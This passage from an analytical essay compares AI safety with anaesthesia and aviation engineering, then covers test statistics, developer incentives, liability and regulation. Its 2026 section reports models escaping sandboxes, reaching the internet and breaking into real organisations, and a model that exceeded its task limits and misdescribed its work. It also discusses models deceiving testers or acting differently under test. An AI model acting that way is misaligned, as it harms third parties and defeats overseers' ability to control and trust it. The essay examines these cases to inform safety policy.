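How much safer did patients become? The pooled studies give these rates, in deaths per million anaesthetics, with countries divided by the UN's Human Development Index:

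| Period | Anaesthesia the only cause, all countries | Same, more developed countries | Same, less developed countries | Death from any cause, all countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 357 | no data | 10,603 |
| 1970s–80s | 52 | 32 | 101 | 4,533 |
| 1990s–2000s | 34 | 25 | 141 | 1,176 |

Others claim a larger improvement, or hardly any. Haller estimates that anaesthetic mortality has fallen a hundredfold since the 1950s, from between 1 in 1,560 and 1 in 3,966 to 1 in 249,321 in 2005. The Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that deaths had fallen from 2 in 10,000 anaesthetics to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000, and *Patient Safety*, an article for American anaesthesiologists, repeats the claim. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) reviewed the literature from 1966 to 2000 and added data from two university practices. He found that mortality had been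 fairly stable in recent decades and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence for the widely cited decline.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Some studies count only deaths caused by anaesthesia alone, while others count every death to which it contributed. For the 1990s and 2000s, Bainbridge and colleagues report a rate of 34 per million by the first method and 143 by the second. Studies also follow patients for different periods, from a day to a month. In Australia, which may have the best data in the world, the official rate rose from 1 in 79,509 to 1 in 56,000 between two successive three-year reports, but Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* says that anaesthesia had not become more dangerous.

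The pooled figures partly reconcile the two sides. Deaths from anaesthesia alone fell by 85% between the first period and the second, and then by only about a third. So there could have been a large improvement over fifty years and a much smaller, hard-to-detect one in the decades that Lagasse called stable.

The timing is evidence against giving the monitoring standards most of the credit, because they date from the 1980s and much of the fall had probably happened by then. Over the whole period, deaths from any cause fell about ninefold and deaths from anaesthesia alone about tenfold, so many of the gains may have come from changes that made all surgery safer. Gaba conceded that no study had been large enough to prove that the monitors saved lives. At 34 deaths per million, a trial with the usual statistical power to detect a halving of that rate would need about 1.4 million patients in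 each arm.

In less developed countries, the rate of deaths from anaesthesia alone did not fall, though the latest figure is based on only 32 deaths. Hospitals there may have lacked the equipment and trained staff to reduce it.

Anaesthesia became much safer, and engineering probably contributed, though nobody knows how much. There is better evidence that the specialty adopted standards and engineered safeguards, though imperfectly. Gaba reported reliable anecdotes of anaesthetised patients being left without an anaesthetist in the room, even in reputable hospitals. Still, anaesthesia shows that an industry can import engineering discipline for a complex task performed on highly varied people, provided that somebody can specify the task and measure whether it is going well.

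### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, whom Byrnes describes as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about extreme AI risk were making a serious mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of what a model is supposed to do, with specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of application. Testers could check the model against it, and outsiders could use it to argue that the model had failed. A company would also have to settle awkward questions before release in order to write it.

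Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026). He had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert in that kind of work, but he watched it closely. According to him, such teams do the following:

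1. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
2. They know the environment in which it must work, including temperatures, vibration, loads and any adversaries.
3. They understand the device well enough to calculate its overall performance from the tolerances of its components, allowing for the chance that some components fail.
4. They compare those calculations with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce a lot of measurements, not just a pass or a fail, so that anything the calculations left out is likely to show up.
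5. They don't fully trust the device until it has gone through realistic full-scale tests and the measurements have matched the predictions.
6. They build it with tedious, box-checking care. They compare the code with the specification, and the specification with what the device will really need to do.
7. They employ competent people who care about getting it right when nobody is watching, in an organisation that analyses faults and near misses and expects the same of its suppliers.

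AI developers could adopt aviation's record-keeping and analysis of near misses now, and they already test complete models before release. But most of those tests produce a score, with no theory to predict what it should be. Nobody can calculate how a model will behave from its billions of internal numbers the way an engineer can calculate a bridge's behaviour from the strength of its steel. Nor can developers list the situations that matter, because customers keep finding new uses for the models. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, similarly complains that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models, while frontier developers have benchmarks. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opposes building superintelligent AI for now.) If developers copied the safety checks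 without the understanding engineers use to decide what to check, the transfer would be superficial.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that could do anything a very capable person can. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written Bezos a specification for running a cloud-computing business, because he and his staff had not yet invented that business. Such an AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do without being told.

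He still calls engineering discipline the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, such as the solar probe's sensor, or an AI that had a chance to seize power irreversibly. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, but he says he doesn't know how to write one.

Achiam's proposal is more plausible for today's models. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who broadly agreed with it about future systems, pointed out that much of current safety work consists of writing such a specification. It covers requests for help with bioweapons, requests for medical advice and questions about whether the model is conscious, and it grows as models improve. A long specification is therefore feasible, but it is much weaker than an engineer's, because writing down a behaviour doesn't make a model behave that way in situations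 its training didn't cover.

### Specifying what must never happen

Instead of describing every correct action, developers could perhaps just list what a model must not do, starting with breaking the law. Byrnes replies that a clever AI that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long it is, while an AI that follows the spirit needs only one item ("Don't do bad things"), so 300 pages would add nothing.

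A long list can help even an AI that follows the list's spirit. A conscientious new doctor still needs to learn the hospital's rules on confidentiality, because good intentions don't settle questions on which decent people disagree. Byrnes is still right that nobody knows how to build a model that reliably follows either kind of list.

Systems safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, can avoid some of these problems. As another reader of Byrnes's post summarised her approach, engineers specify the outcomes they can't accept, identify the states of the system in which something beyond their control could cause one, and design the system to stay out of those states. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, they design the system so that the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm, and they don't have to predict where lightning will strike.

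For an AI agent that maintains a company's database, for example, the unacceptable outcome is permanent loss of the customer records. The dangerous state is one in which the agent has permission to delete records and no recent backup exists. The company can have an ordinary program withdraw that permission whenever the backup is out of date, and it can verify the program by ordinary methods, without having to predict what the agent will decide. The gas connectors in anaesthesia likewise make one disastrous act impossible without specifying everything that a good anaesthetist does.

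This seems to answer Byrnes wherever the safeguard sits outside the model, since his argument is about making the model itself obey. There is also some evidence that the methods carry over. Kierans and colleagues cite work by Rismani and others in which Leveson's hazard analysis and an older engineering method found hazards in machine-learning projects, though the methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

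The approach is much weaker when the dangerous product is information. If a user asks how a virus spreads, the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next, and no permission system can control that. The approach also covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of, and a more capable agent may find others. A datacentre's emergency power switch is simple enough to engineer to a high standard, as a third reader suggested, but somebody still has to notice in time that it is needed.

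### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose that a developer can at least recognise one kind of serious failure when it occurs. It runs 10,000 tests and sees none. Let p be the true failure rate, and assume that the tests are independent of each other and come from the same mix of conversations as real use. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

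(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Bainbridge and colleagues used it to set a minimum of 3,000 patients for each study, because they expected death rates below 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 300,000 failures over a billion conversations. The real number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that.

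Aviation's target for a failure that would cause a catastrophe is about one per billion flight hours. That can't be compared directly with a failure rate per conversation, because the units differ and most bad answers are far less serious than a crash. But testing couldn't demonstrate aviation's rate either. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

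Aircraft makers calculate it instead. Say an aircraft has three independent systems, any one of which can keep it flying, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a billion. Engineers can only do this calculation if they know how often each system fails and are confident that the systems fail independently. That takes the kind of understanding Byrnes finds missing in AI.

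Developers can automate their tests and run far more than 10,000. Thirty million tests with no failures would lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, or up to 100 failures in a billion conversations. But a person or another model has to judge the answers, and a judge that misses half of the failures doubles the bound.

The larger problem is that the tests may not represent real use. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are of a kind the developer didn't think to test. In a billion conversations, that is 10 million, and the clean tests put no upper limit on how many of them fail. If one in ten fails, that is a million failures, over three times the supposed maximum, and running more of the same tests would never reveal them.

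Anaesthesia shows how large this effect can be. A hospital that measured deaths only among grade 1 patients would expect 557 deaths per million. If one patient in a hundred were in grade 5 instead, the true rate would be about 3,300 per million, or about six times as high. Anaesthetists can correct for this because they have a grading scale and know which patients they are treating. No comparable scale exists for everything that people might ask a model to do.

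Byrnes describes this as the difference between reliability and robustness. A car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He accepts that language models could become very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but says they aren't robust. He notes that nobody has built one that users can't "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its rules. People who try to do this deliberately look for conversations the tests missed, so even a small gap in the tests can account for a large share of the failures.

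As models gradually improve, trial and error would probably close the gaps that cause small, frequent failures. Byrnes argues that it would not work for a catastrophic failure, because the first system able to cause a catastrophe would be operating in a world very different from any safe test. He compares relying on such tests to checking whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by setting off a smaller one first.

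MIRI's engineer also worries about hidden failures, such as a flat spare tyre, which operators don't notice in normal running. If the pulse oximeter made anaesthesia safer, it did so by making a hidden failure evident, because it shows falling oxygen before the patient looks unwell. AI training can do the reverse and hide a failure that was evident. A model trained to pass tests for deception may become more honest, or it may become better at deceiving the testers. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results would be misleading even on a perfectly representative set of questions.

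### Advantages over medicine

In some ways, though, AI developers have a much easier job than hospitals. Unlike patients, all copies of a given version of a model are identical. When a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can record what people ask and how the model answers, subject to its privacy promises. It can then draw its tests from real conversations, so that they largely represent recent use. If it finds a fault, it can update every copy within hours, whereas hospitals had to buy pulse oximeters and train staff to use them, one operating theatre after another.

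This central control is an advantage. For common failures, it may outweigh the lack of a specification, because a developer can measure how often they occur and assign a fix at random.

It helps less with rare failures, and a trick that defeats one of a model's identical copies will probably defeat them all on the same day. Engineers can build reliable systems from unreliable parts, but the one-in-a-billion figure for the aircraft holds only if its three systems fail independently. Three copies of the same model, checking each other's work, are likely to share the same blind spots, so they would probably provide less redundancy than a commenter on Byrnes's post hoped to get from a datacentre full of mostly well-behaved AIs. Developers could use different models as checkers, though models trained on similar data may share some blind spots too.

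Updating a model is also less precise than repairing a machine. An airline can replace a faulty valve without affecting the wings, but retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others, so the developer has to repeat its tests. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anybody can run a private copy that sends the developer no logs and receives no updates.

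Developers can also work on a narrower task, as anaesthetists did. They can sell a model for one purpose, limit the tools it can use, or confine it to an isolated computer. One of Byrnes's readers suggested giving the public good but limited AIs and keeping the most powerful ones for carefully controlled, narrow settings.

Limits on an AI model's use can define its operating conditions only if they restrict what users actually do. Drug regulators approve a medicine for stated medical conditions, but doctors may often legally prescribe it for others, so the approved uses don't describe all the real ones. An AI company's terms of service are an even weaker limit, because users can ignore them without anyone noticing. By contrast, if a model only writes mathematical proofs, a separate program checks every proof, and the computer has no network connection, an engineer could write the model's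 operating conditions on a single page. But customers could no longer use it for most of the things they now pay for.

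## Commercial incentives and who bears the harm

People tend to attribute a developer's reluctance to narrow its model's uses to "incentives", a word that covers two conditions: whether safety costs the organisation money, and whether a failure hurts the people who make the decisions. Operators have *shared exposure* when a failure of their system harms them as well, as a crash does a pilot. An organisation's financial stake in safety can differ from its operators' physical stake. Delaying a flight in bad weather costs the airline money even though the pilot's life may depend on it, and a hospital can lose money on a botched operation without any of its staff being hurt.

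### What hospitals earn from surgical complications

In *Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances* (JAMA, 2013), Eappen, Lane and colleagues examined 34,256 surgical admissions in 2010 to a group of 12 non-profit hospitals in the southern United States. Complications occurred in 5.3% of admissions. For each patient, the researchers calculated the *contribution margin*, which is the payment the hospital received minus the variable costs of treating that patient, such as drugs and supplies. This margin helps pay for buildings and other fixed costs. Among privately insured patients, it was $39,017 higher for those with complications than for those without ($55,953 against $16,936). Among Medicare patients, it was $1,749 higher for those with complications.

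A hospital manager who wants to spend money on preventing complications can't promise that the hospital will get it back, because much of the saving goes to the insurer. Nobody concluded that surgeons were harming patients for money.

Another study seems to contradict this one. *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances* covers 276 bowel operations at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, 22% of which led to complications. At Medicare's rates, the hospital would have made $131 on each patient without complications and lost $12,528 on each patient with them. But this is the total margin, which also subtracts a share of the fixed costs. The contribution margin can be worked out from the study's averages:

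| Average per patient | No complication | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment at Medicare rates | $23,231 | $35,651 |
| Variable costs | $8,535 | $17,848 |
| Fixed costs | $14,516 | $30,339 |
| Contribution margin | $14,696 | $17,803 |
| Total margin | $131 | −$12,528 |

By Eappen's measure, the contribution margin, complications left the Pennsylvania hospital about $3,100 better off per patient. Eappen and colleagues also found that the total margin fell by $7,435 per patient while the contribution margin rose. The two studies mostly agree, and the main question is which margin a hospital should care about.

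Whether a hospital gains or loses money on complications depends on whether its beds are full. A hospital with empty beds has to pay its fixed costs anyway, so it can gain from the extra payment. But complications more than doubled the length of stay in Pennsylvania. If other patients had been waiting, the hospital could have used the same bed for two uncomplicated operations and earned a contribution of about $29,400, instead of $17,803 from one complicated operation. A full hospital therefore loses money on complications. Complications raised hospital costs in every study covered by *Financial burden of postoperative complications following colonic resection*, but costs alone don't show the effect on margins. Lavender, Mythen and colleagues (2015) still called that effect controversial in *Impact of postsurgical complications on hospital costs and margins*.

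Payments that reward complications are a poor explanation for medicine's trouble with aviation's practices. Ontario's hospitals got most of their money from fixed annual budgets when they adopted the surgical checklist, so a complication added costs but little or no revenue. Yet the checklist made no detectable difference. The US veterans' hospitals also run on public budgets, and their team training may well have worked. How a hospital is paid probably affects how much it spends on prevention, but it doesn't explain the apparent difference between these two results.

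### Pilots and the people who employ them

Pilots follow checklists that surgeons resent. Many people explain the difference by pointing out that pilots, unlike surgeons, can be killed when something goes wrong. If they are right, any practice that relies on people being careful when nobody is watching will work less well outside the cockpit.

Pilots' personal stake in avoiding a crash surely matters, but it can't by itself explain why flying became far safer, because that stake stayed the same. Pilots had just as much to lose in 1935, when two experts took off with the controls locked, and in 1977, when the captain who began the fatal take-off at Tenerife died with his passengers. Their stake may explain why they accepted the new practices once somebody had developed them.

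Shared exposure also can't explain the behaviour of airline executives, who set the budgets for maintenance and training but seldom fly on the aircraft they are responsible for. At a rate of one fatal crash in 4.5 million departures, an executive who flies 50 times a year runs an annual risk of about 1 in 90,000. Cutting maintenance enough to double every passenger's risk would add only another 1 in 90,000 to her own, which is too little to influence a budget. Even a short-haul pilot who makes 400 flights a year has an annual risk of only about 1 in 11,000. Shared exposure must work mainly on particular occasions, when a pilot can see ice on the wings and has the authority to stay on the ground.

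Aircraft makers are even further removed from the harm. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX, and how pilots weren't told about important differences in one of its systems. The pilots' own lives were at risk, but they lacked the information to act on that risk.

Penalties discipline aviation executives and manufacturers. The FAA can ground their aircraft, passengers can choose another airline, and bereaved families can sue. Anaesthetists don't share their patients' risk either, but their specialty became much safer after malpractice insurance costs soared. Sharing the risk is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, although it probably helps with routine care at the front line. The people who decide when a frontier developer trains and releases a model are in much the same position as Boeing's managers, so what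 matters most is whether they face similar penalties.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its stock-market listing

Safety can be a selling point for a frontier developer. Businesses want models that do what they are told, and Anthropic courts them by stressing how careful it is, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The commercial incentive to be safe is much weaker when the victims aren't customers. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The victims of airline accidents are mostly the airline's own passengers, but an organisation whose systems an AI agent enters may never have bought anything from the developer.

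The best evidence that commercial pressure weakens safety commitments is that Anthropic made one and later withdrew it. In September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrow the safeguards. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to a set of more flexible responses. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

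The February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a voluntary framework and notes that the risks to society depend on many developers. Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July. A company should change its rules when it learns something new, but it hasn't really bound itself if it can remove a rule before the rule becomes expensive. Judged by the four questions, no one had shown that the pledge to pause had ever changed a costly decision, and nobody outside the company could penalise Anthropic for removing it.

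Anthropic did accept a cost for a different restriction in the same month. It refused to give the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). So commercial pressure doesn't override every commitment. The difference may be that turning down a customer doesn't let rivals overtake Anthropic technically, whereas stopping training could.

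Far more money is at stake now than in 2023. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $107.3 billion, including private sales to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, but an operating loss of $567 million. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, citing the listing document, reports that slower growth could strain the company's finances because customers pay mostly for what they use, while much of the computing bill is fixed.

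Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to push Anthropic into taking more risk. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance investors' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If he is right, safety depends heavily on the judgement of the seven founders, whose combined shares were worth an estimated $150 billion at the offer price (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

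A scandal would reduce their wealth by hurting the share price, and most of them can't sell for up to a year. But they are equally exposed to the risk of falling behind OpenAI, which they face every quarter.

The listing document devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It admitted that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call that it could get wrong, and that other developers may not adopt similar safeguards. It also told investors that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, so it might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes this passage.

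These admissions are more credible than a blog post because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But companies disclose risks largely to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim that nobody warned them, and disclosing a risk doesn't oblige them to reduce it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

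### The halts of 2026

In the months before the listing, though, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work that they could have continued.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, at the end of August, that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

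OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and restarted training on 1 October. The tests were useful because they revealed weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't known about.

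OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task or tell users clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. The news came out the same day Anthropic launched a new model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

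OpenAI judged the model below its standard for release even though it had become better at finishing difficult tasks, which is what customers pay for. This is the best evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition.

Two things weaken the evidence. First, an agent that exceeds its authority and then misdescribes its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interest was fairly close to the public's. Second, OpenAI lost less than a whole model, because it kept the underlying system for further training and could go on selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. In October it was still seeking new investment at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the cancellation doesn't seem to have deterred investors.

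Outside pressure may have contributed too. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the week of the cancellation. The effect of this pressure is hard to judge, but if it was large, the halt is evidence that penalties work on AI developers as they do on aircraft makers.

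Neither company has said publicly what its halts cost, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a pause might cost a developer of its size. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion on its computing and other commitments within twelve months, or about $2.7 billion every two weeks. Only some of that computing is used to train new models, and the company could use idle machines to serve customers, so a pause would waste less than this. Lost growth could matter more. At growth of 47% a quarter, a pause that delayed everything by two weeks would leave revenue about 6%, or roughly $1 billion a quarter, below what it would otherwise have been. A year's delay would leave it almost 80% lower. Both figures are too high, because models already on sale would continue to attract customers and no company grows at that rate for long, but the cost still rises steeply with the length of the pause.

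This helps reconcile the halts with the dropped pledge. A developer can absorb a pause of a few weeks, but Anthropic's pledge had no time limit and might have required a halt of a year or more if the safeguards proved hard to build. Anthropic probably had enough cash for that, with $131.8 billion at the end of September, but its rivals could have used the year to take its customers.

The halts also had different triggers from the one in the pledge. The pauses came after a model had escaped or broken into something, and the release was cancelled after a model had failed its tests. Under the pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop because it lacked adequate safeguards, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. The FAA acts on both kinds of trigger, grounding aircraft after crashes and refusing to certify a design until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe.

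### Would a global catastrophe count as shared exposure?

AI developers would die in a catastrophe that killed everybody, but that shared exposure may not restrain them as it restrains pilots. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic still develops AI, whereas no airline pilot would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

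A pilot who refuses to take off in a storm, however, removes the whole of his risk from that flight. A developer who stops training is still on the plane. How much safer he becomes depends on what his rivals do, and on how the catastrophe would come about. Suppose there are five developers, and compare three sets of assumptions, with made-up numbers:

| Assumption | All five continue | One stops | All stop |
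| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer separately has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe | 9.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Whoever first builds a certain kind of system has a 10% chance of causing it | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| As above, but the leader is careful (5%), the others are not (12%), and the leader is the one who stops | 5% | 12% | 0% |

In the first row, one firm's restraint removes nearly a fifth of the danger, and with only two developers it would remove about half. In the second row, stopping only changes who causes the disaster, and in the third it makes things worse. So the claim that a single firm can't reduce its own risk holds if AI development is a race to one dangerous system, but not if the danger comes from many separate accidents. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 look more like separate accidents, while developers who fear a takeover by a very capable AI are usually thinking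 of a race.

The third row is also the most convenient for a developer to believe. Any of the five developers can think it is the careful one and conclude that it has a duty to stay ahead. That belief could be right, but a company with a trillion-dollar valuation isn't an impartial judge of it.

Competing developers still have some room for restraint. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for three months and stay ahead. Restraint can also spread between companies, and in September both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slower pace.

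The last column is the same in all three rows. Everyone is safest if everyone stops, so shared exposure gives developers a reason to want an agreement even when it gives them little reason to act alone. Anthropic has taken roughly this position. Mowshowitz reads the listing document as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In a June 2026 post, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, the company said a pause is hard to agree on because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Fear of a shared disaster doesn't solve that problem unless somebody can check that the others have stopped.

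Most harm from AI will be much less severe than a global catastrophe. When someone uses a model to defraud a pensioner or attack a hospital's computers, the developer's staff are not harmed.

### Liability and insurance as substitutes

If decision-makers don't share the harm, the law can make them pay for it. American courts generally ask whether a defendant was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues point out that following common practice doesn't always protect a defendant. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio, even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer could therefore be negligent even if its rivals were equally careless, and courts may give some weight to voluntary safety standards.

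Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later put the idea into a formula. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. P × L is then $10 million, so the developer should spend up to that amount on preventing it. If the developer expects to pay for the damage, it has a financial reason to do so.

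This reasoning fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. The developer should spend up to $1 billion a year to prevent a $10 trillion loss with the same probability. But shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so a company worth $1.5 trillion has an expected loss of only $150 million a year. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, and the very largest might leave no court to enforce it.

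Liability can also be weak for ordinary harm, as it is in medicine. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) matched malpractice claims to the New York hospital records that later supplied the upper estimate in the 1999 report. Fewer than 2% of the injuries caused by negligence had led to a claim. Patients often don't know that a mistake harmed them, and the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may not know whether the criminal used a model, or which one. Fear of lawsuits can also make people less candid about their mistakes.

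It will often also be hard to prove who caused the harm, because a criminal may have chosen to misuse the model. One way to handle this comes from nuclear law, under which operators who failed to provide adequate security remain liable for damage done by intruders. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to remain responsible for misuse in a similar way.

Insurance could in principle do better than lawsuits, because an insurer has a reason to act before an accident. It can inspect developers, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover the worst. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, courts and credit-rating agencies increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum.

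But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. They also rely on customers' accidents being mostly independent, as house fires are, but failures in identical copies of a model are correlated. Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and it also doubted that insurers had the expertise (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

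The law is unsettled. The EU adopted a revised directive on defective products, which covers software, in 2024, but the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. In the United States, developers mostly face general negligence law and individual cases such as Florida's. These may be quite effective for everyday harm, since the developers are rich enough to be worth suing, but they are no substitute for shared exposure in a catastrophe.

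The American nuclear industry faced the same gap between possible damage and available insurance. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the industry's liability at roughly the amount of insurance it could obtain. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage, as Kierans and colleagues note. A later part of the scheme is more interesting for AI because it gives each reactor owner a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. If an accident exhausts the plant's own insurance, the owners of every other large reactor in the country have to contribute.

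Frontier developers already have some of that interest. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its business. A compulsory pool would make developers help pay for each other's accidents, which might give them a reason to report a reckless rival instead of racing it. They are unlikely to set one up voluntarily, because the most careful company would be agreeing to pay for the mistakes of the least careful. American reactor owners contribute to their pool because federal law requires it and they cannot operate without a federal licence.

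## Many regulators and no single authority

In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor and a federal certificate to run an airline, but it needs no permission to release a frontier model. A hospital needs permission from several bodies, but no single body is responsible for its safety.

People use "regulator" for bodies with very different powers. Some can stop operations, for example by grounding an aircraft or closing a hospital. A standard-setter writes rules, often without any power to enforce them. An accreditor checks and certifies that an organisation meets a standard, and its strongest penalty is withdrawing the certificate. An investigator works out why an accident happened and recommends changes. One agency could do all four jobs, but it would then investigate accidents involving aircraft it had approved, which would give it a reason to blame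 the pilot rather than the aircraft.

| Job | US hospitals | US aviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set standards | The federal agency that runs Medicare, state governments, private accreditors | FAA |
| Check compliance | Private accreditors such as the Joint Commission, state inspectors | FAA, which delegates much of the work on new aircraft to their makers |
| Stop operations | State health departments (hospital licences), state medical boards (doctors' licences), Medicare's agency (payment) | FAA |
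| Investigate accidents | Mostly the hospital itself, sometimes a state department | National Transportation Safety Board |

A hospital that wants Medicare payments must meet federal conditions, and accreditation by an approved private body counts as proof that it does. Hospitals pay the accreditor for its inspections. The agency that runs Medicare can stop paying a hospital that doesn't meet the conditions, but it rarely does, because many hospitals couldn't survive the loss and their patients would have to go elsewhere.

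### How a practice gets lost between agencies

Since 2004 the Joint Commission, the largest private accreditor, has required surgical teams to pause before the incision and confirm that they have the right patient, operation and site. Suppose a surgeon habitually talks through the pause. The accreditor's inspectors come every few years and mostly see the hospital's policy and completed forms. The nurses see the problem every week, but they can only tell managers, whose hospital depends on the surgeon for income. The state medical board could suspend the surgeon's licence, but it acts mainly on complaints, and no patient has complained. If the surgeon eventually operates on the wrong knee, the hospital investigates itself, and a hospital with the same problem in the next state may never hear about it.

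In this example, the people who know about the failure can't order a correction, because only bodies that don't know about it have that power. Paperwork is the only part of the practice that each body can check by itself, so it is the part most likely to survive. In this way, fragmentation can make the transfer of a practice superficial even if everyone involved does their job properly.

This argument rests on how the system is built, and the evidence for it is mixed. A single ministry funds Ontario's hospitals, but the surgical checklist made no detectable difference there. England also has a national health service, and Matching Michigan added nothing measurable to a decline in infections that was already under way. The American veterans' hospitals, which also belong to one organisation, may have done better. But their leaders required training and followed it up, whereas Ontario's ministry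 asked hospitals to report how often they used the checklist. A single authority probably helps only if it uses its power to change how people work.

### Who could stop a model in December 2026

| Body | What it can do | Can it halt a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Demand information, test models, fine developers, require them to restrict or recall a model | Yes, within the EU |
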